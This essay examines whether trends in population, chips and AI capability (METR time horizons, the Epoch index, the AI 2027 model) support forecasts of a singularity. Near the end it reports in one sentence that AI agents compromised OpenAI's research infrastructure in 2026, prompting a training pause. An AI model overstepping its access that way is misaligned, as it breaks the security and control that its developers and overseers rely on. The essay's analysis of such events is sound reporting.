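Measuring time back from the present on logarithmic scales, as Kurzweil's chart does, makes this worse. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened, so the plotted gaps must fall towards zero as they approach the present. In any list of 27 events that starts 10 billion years ago and ends 5 years ago, each event is on average about 2.3 times as old as the next. If the author spreads the events fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, the points will lie close to a straight line, whatever the events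 are.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the charge of bias by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Modis. They all showed much the same acceleration, which makes it unlikely that one person's choices explain the pattern. But the lists all come from people who lived at about the same time and probably shared a preference for recent events and human ones, so their agreement doesn't rule out a common bias.

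Modis accepts that the milestones have come closer together but interprets them as the first half of a logistic curve. He places the curve's midpoint around the present, so the gaps should now lengthen. Both interpretations fit the milestones so far. Later ones could show which is right, if people could agree on what counts as a milestone. The current list counts the invention of zero and the fall of Rome as one milestone, but controlling fire and learning to start it as two.

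Bellina and colleagues obtain a singularity in 2058, give or take 18 years, from the list of 27 events. A different list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gives 2016, which had already passed. Earlier fits to the two lists had given 2029 and 2027. Part of the difference may come from counting the events' ages back from the wrong year. Bellina and colleagues count from 2020, which puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970 and the internet in 2015. These dates are about twenty years too late, as though the ages had originally been counted from 2000. Correcting this would move their singularity from 2058 to about 2038.

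Population estimates show that change has accelerated over the very long run, without relying on lists of chosen events. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than a thousandth of a percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Even large errors in the ancient estimates could not remove a difference of that size. The lists add a date for the singularity in which the acceleration ends, but that date is the result most affected by which events are chosen and when the chart is made.

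### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) considers a sharp acceleration in growth caused by computers and AI. He asks what the economy would look like if such a singularity were approaching, rather than extending a curve. The result depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, cheap computing does not face the kind of bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti describe. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant, and owners of capital receive a rising share of income.

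This model makes predictions that economists can check before a singularity arrives. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and capital's share of income should be moving towards 100 percent. Nordhaus made six predictions, and the data moved in the opposite direction for four of them, including productivity growth, which was slowing. He concluded that a singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises as not before 2100.

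Nordhaus's tests are more informative than a fitted date because they check for the proposed cause of the acceleration as well as its result. But his data predates the recent progress in AI, and the tests would detect only a singularity that builds up slowly across the whole economy. In Moravec's model of people and computers working together, progress looks ordinary until the last few years before the singularity, so earlier economic statistics would show nothing unusual. The tests are therefore good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by the mid-2010s, but weak evidence about the rest of the century.

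### What a missed date refutes

The 1960 forecast was that the population would become infinite in 2026 if it continued to grow as it had for two thousand years. It did not, and the missed date shows that the formula does not describe the decades after the 1960s. The formula still fits the estimates up to 1958 as well as it ever did.

The failed forecast for 2026 also does not refute the idea that more people produce more ideas. The change came in the next step of the loop, where better technology leads to more people. Kremer's model includes both steps and can account for both the long acceleration and the slowdown. A theory in which population has no effect on invention would need another explanation for the acceleration.

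An infinite population also has little to do with most kinds of technological singularity. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that can design better machines, and it could happen while the human population was falling. If someone builds such a machine in 2047, the matching date will not show that Roodman's curve was right, because the curve describes total output, not what machines can do. It would be stronger evidence if output kept following the curve for the next two decades. If output falls behind, a new fit will probably give a later date, as it did for population.

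## Extrapolating technology trends, from chips to AI

Records of a single technology are shorter than records of population or world output, but they are more exact, so they allow a better test of how far a trend can be extended. The most famous is the record of computer chips.

### What Moore's law doubled

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He changed the doubling period to two years in 1975, and David House, an Intel executive, proposed 18 months. Modis regards these changes as a sign, though not proof, that chips were following an S-curve.

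Over a long time, the choice of doubling period matters greatly. Thorstad gives figures of 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years. Someone using Moore's first doubling period of one year would have expected 50 doublings, and a transistor count more than 30 million times too high.

For decades, smaller transistors also let processors run faster. That largely stopped in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, and designers began to put several processors on each chip instead. If Moore's law is taken to be about speed, it ended then. Transistor numbers kept rising, but Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that doubling them now took closer to two and a half years than two. Over twenty years, that slowdown would reduce the increase from 1,024-fold to 256-fold.

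Forecasts that the trend would stop have done no better than forecasts that it would never slow. Moore expected it to end around 2015, and Kurzweil before 2020. Modis argued in 2012 that at most three doublings were left, so transistor numbers would rise less than eightfold. Intel's largest processor at the time had about 3 billion transistors, which put his limit at roughly 25 billion. Each of the two chips in the 114-billion-transistor processor of 2022 exceeds that limit more than twofold. Modis also thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use it.

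### S-curves on top of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one levels off, a new one takes over, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that growth across the whole series remains exponential. Modis replies that the series as a whole also follows an S-curve and levels off.

Each of them has to assume something different about how often new technologies arrive. Suppose every new technology raises performance tenfold before it levels off. If a new one arrives every ten years, performance rises tenfold per decade, which is exponential growth. If the waits are 10, 20 and 40 years, and keep doubling, performance still rises without limit, but more and more slowly. It reaches 1,000 times its original level after 70 years, and the next tenfold rise takes another 80. If the waits are 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years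 and so on, infinitely many technologies arrive within 20 years.

Stacked S-curves can therefore add up to almost any kind of growth, depending on when each new technology arrives and how much it adds. The shape of the earlier curves doesn't determine either. Kurzweil needs a reason to expect successors on schedule, such as a working prototype that could replace present chips, and Modis needs one to expect a ceiling on the whole series. The laws of physics do set a ceiling, but it is so far above present chips that it is little help in forecasting the next few decades.

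### How far ahead can a trend be extended?

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by applying it to data up to some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage per year, was among the most accurate. Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles, did slightly better.

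The two laws gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially, so cumulative production doubled at regular intervals. If production stopped growing, progress would continue at the same rate under Moore's law but slow down under Wright's law. The AI record is ambiguous in the same way. Globaia, a site that displays AI trends, puts the growth of computing power at fivefold per year, and a trend that depends on such growth can't continue after the growth ends unless something else replaces it.

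Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. In the simplest version, if σ is the typical size of a shock, a forecast made from m years of data has a typical error τ years later of

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The second comes from error in the estimated slope of the trend, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far into the future as the data go into the past.

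| Years ahead | Error with 20 years of data | Error with 3 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ | 1.2σ |
| 3 | 1.9σ | 2.4σ |
| 10 | 3.9σ | 6.6σ |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 12.4σ |

Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on 53 technologies, and the actual errors were about as large as it predicted. This is good evidence that technology trends are worth extending for a few years and that forecasters can accurately state how uncertain they are. It is weaker evidence about a singularity, because the formula assumes that the same process continues, with no ceiling and no acceleration. The sample may also underrepresent technologies that failed early, since they are less likely to have left a long record of costs.

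### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an equation for such a curve, in which the rate is only 1 percent below its initial value at 1 percent of the ceiling. The rate is 10 percent below its initial value at 10 percent of the ceiling, and half its initial value at 50 percent.

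A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of a slowdown will therefore have little of the growth left to predict. Suppose a technology starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every year. It takes almost seven years to reach 10 percent of the ceiling, and over that time its growth rate falls by less than a tenth, which ordinary measurement errors could easily hide. It then takes only about three more years to reach 50 percent, and another three to reach 90 percent.

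### What METR measures

The closest thing to Moore's law for AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR uses the results to estimate its chance of success at every task length. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

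A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, and the AI usually takes much less. The AI's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

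OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

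METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and compared the old and new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. For the period since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the apparent speed-up in that comparison therefore came from changing the test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a latest fit of 129 days since 2023, with a range from 104 to 158, based on data retrieved in October 2026.

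Even that figure leaves out the newest models, because the test has too few hard tasks to measure them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fox had already described the results as especially noisy in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, when the longest horizon was 12 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to create, because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes.

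Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts part of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear rules for success, and it compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor. It found that AI does worse on messier tasks. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do any day's work. But these problems would distort the doubling time only if the gap between test tasks and real work were changing.

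### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score depends on which tests it does well on and how hard they are, so the index can still separate two models after both have mastered the easier tests. Globaia's display of the data shows the best score rising from 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same later that month.

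That is an average of 14 points a year, but the pace varied. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the end of 2025, found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. A sudden 90 percent increase in the growth rate in April 2024 best fit the data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the record set a year later was 20 points higher, again above the average pace.

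The index is roughly logarithmic, like a chess rating, so a straight line on it and an exponential curve of time horizons can describe the same progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which each point means the same amount of improvement, and that without one, nobody can establish whether AI itself is improving exponentially. Forecasters can still ask when a score will pass a particular level, since the answer is the same on any scale.

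### Three readings of the same data

The simplest reading is steady exponential growth. METR compared exponential, straight-line and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential clearly fit best. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. However, the comparison of the first three fits predates most of the models that suggest a faster pace.

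A second reading is that growth is superexponential, with ever shorter doubling times. The shorter doubling time since 2023 is evidence for this, but a single switch to a faster exponential would explain it equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, mostly tests of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for good results. Companies began using much more of it in 2024 to develop "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

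A total can also look superexponential when none of its parts is. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold a year and levels off. If one company starts at 10 and triples every year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, the total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. The total therefore grows 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold in successive years, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

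The third reading is logistic. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint had already passed. The paper's main purpose was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. An ordinary logistic curve past its midpoint has less than one doubling left. The longest horizons were then around five hours, so the ceiling would have been around ten. METR soon measured a horizon of 12 hours, and then horizons too long for it to measure reliably. These results rule out a midpoint that early, but a later one is still possible.

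METR's estimate of the doubling time is too uncertain to show whether growth is nearing a ceiling. If the true doubling time is now 158 days, rather than the central estimate of 129, growth is about 18 percent slower than estimated. A logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by that much when it reaches 18 percent of its ceiling, with less than a sixfold increase left. The data are also consistent with a ceiling a million times higher, or with no ceiling.

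All three readings in the table start from a horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of 129 days. In the second, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The third has a ceiling of 1,000 hours (about half a working year), chosen only for illustration.

| Years later | Exponential | Doublings 10% shorter each time | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 hours | 143 hours | 107 hours |
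| 2 | 808 hours | 3,900 hours | 467 hours |
| 3 | 5,700 hours | 4 million hours | 865 hours |
| 4 | 41,000 hours | No value | 979 hours |

The forecasts are so close after one year that METR's test could hardly distinguish them, even if it had enough long tasks, but after three years they predict very different futures.

### The model behind AI 2027

The second column of the table follows a rule from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. One of the models behind its dates extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of the best programmers at AI companies. In the version that attracted most attention, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that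 3.24, and the total for infinitely many is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The first ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, take 26 months. The next ten take only nine.

There were two reasons to expect shorter doublings. Someone who can do a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, while going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task might require new ones. And a system that could do tasks of any length, as people arguably can, would have an infinite horizon. But that infinity could be only a coordinate singularity, an artifact of the measure, and need not mean infinite intelligence.

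In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the model's curve fitted past time horizons poorly and that the model reached its conclusion almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. If the first doubling takes 4 months and later doublings get shorter, a system that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 27 months. A system that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, takes about 36 months. With steady exponential growth, the same two systems would need 44 and 91 months. The model's result depended mostly on the assumption that doublings shrink, and the record was too short to test it.

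Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which derives progress from computing power and research effort. The new model still allows each doubling to be easier than the last, but its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the original's. A METR researcher has since published a simplified version, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

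Titotal criticised the model, but events could still follow the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026) that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. He relied on measurements made inside an AI company, which are better evidence of a feedback loop than the shape of a public curve.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

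Those measurements came from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview about fifteen of its staff between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

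METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, about 80 percent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with a great deal of uncertainty. People still led the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. The estimate relied partly on models that Anthropic had not released, and without them the figure was about 1.7.

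METR also cautioned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than METR's baseline, for example, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.5-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls little weight.

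Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would have given others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

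In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents completed tasks for its researchers without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

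A success rate that has doubled to 46 percent can double only once more, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The rate would rise without any change in the agents if researchers learned to delegate the kinds of work that agents do well, but it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

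The same article reports who came up with the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited only people.

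None of this measures how much faster the company's research has become overall. OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), acknowledged that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that the tasks hardest to automate would increasingly limit progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, likewise argues that more code may not speed up research by the same amount, because the rest of the work can become the bottleneck.

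The best available measure of OpenAI's results shows a much smaller change than Anthropic's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the whole industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher. The comparison is rough because the two trends cover different periods and models, but it is a reason not to assume that every company's research has doubled in speed.

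### From next year to infinity

People often use the same rising curve to support three forecasts that need very different evidence: that AI will keep improving for another year or two, that it will pass human level, and that it will reach a singularity.

The short forecast assumes only that the causes of recent progress will continue, and it has the most support. Technology trends usually last from one year to the next, and all three readings of METR's data imply large gains within a year. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. The most obvious threat to the forecast is a decision to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,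 called for the whole industry to slow its work that September.

A forecast of human-level AI also needs to show that the measure reflects the ability being forecast. A time horizon of 2,000 hours would not show that AI could replace a researcher for a year if the tasks were all tidy programming problems. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. If the doubling time is 129 days in every field, a field where AI's time horizon is 1,000 times shorter is ten doublings behind, or about three and a half years. The delay could be much longer in fields that improve more slowly. A direct test would be better than any extrapolation. It would give AI systems whole research projects, including the choice of what to study, and compare their results with those of experienced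 people.

A forecast of a finite-time singularity needs evidence that the acceleration will continue in a particular way. Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled in a year. If it doubles again every calendar year, progress remains finite on every date. If it instead doubles each time the company completes another two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the result is a speed explosion like Yudkowsky's, which reaches a singularity in two years. A single doubling is consistent with both patterns, and also with a pace that now stays constant.

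To tell them apart, researchers would need to know the generation times and whether they keep falling. According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. But their training may have overlapped, and the dates do not show whether each model helped to design the next. Even if each one did, three rounds about a month or two apart would be no evidence that later rounds could take a day, a second or a microsecond, as a singularity would require.
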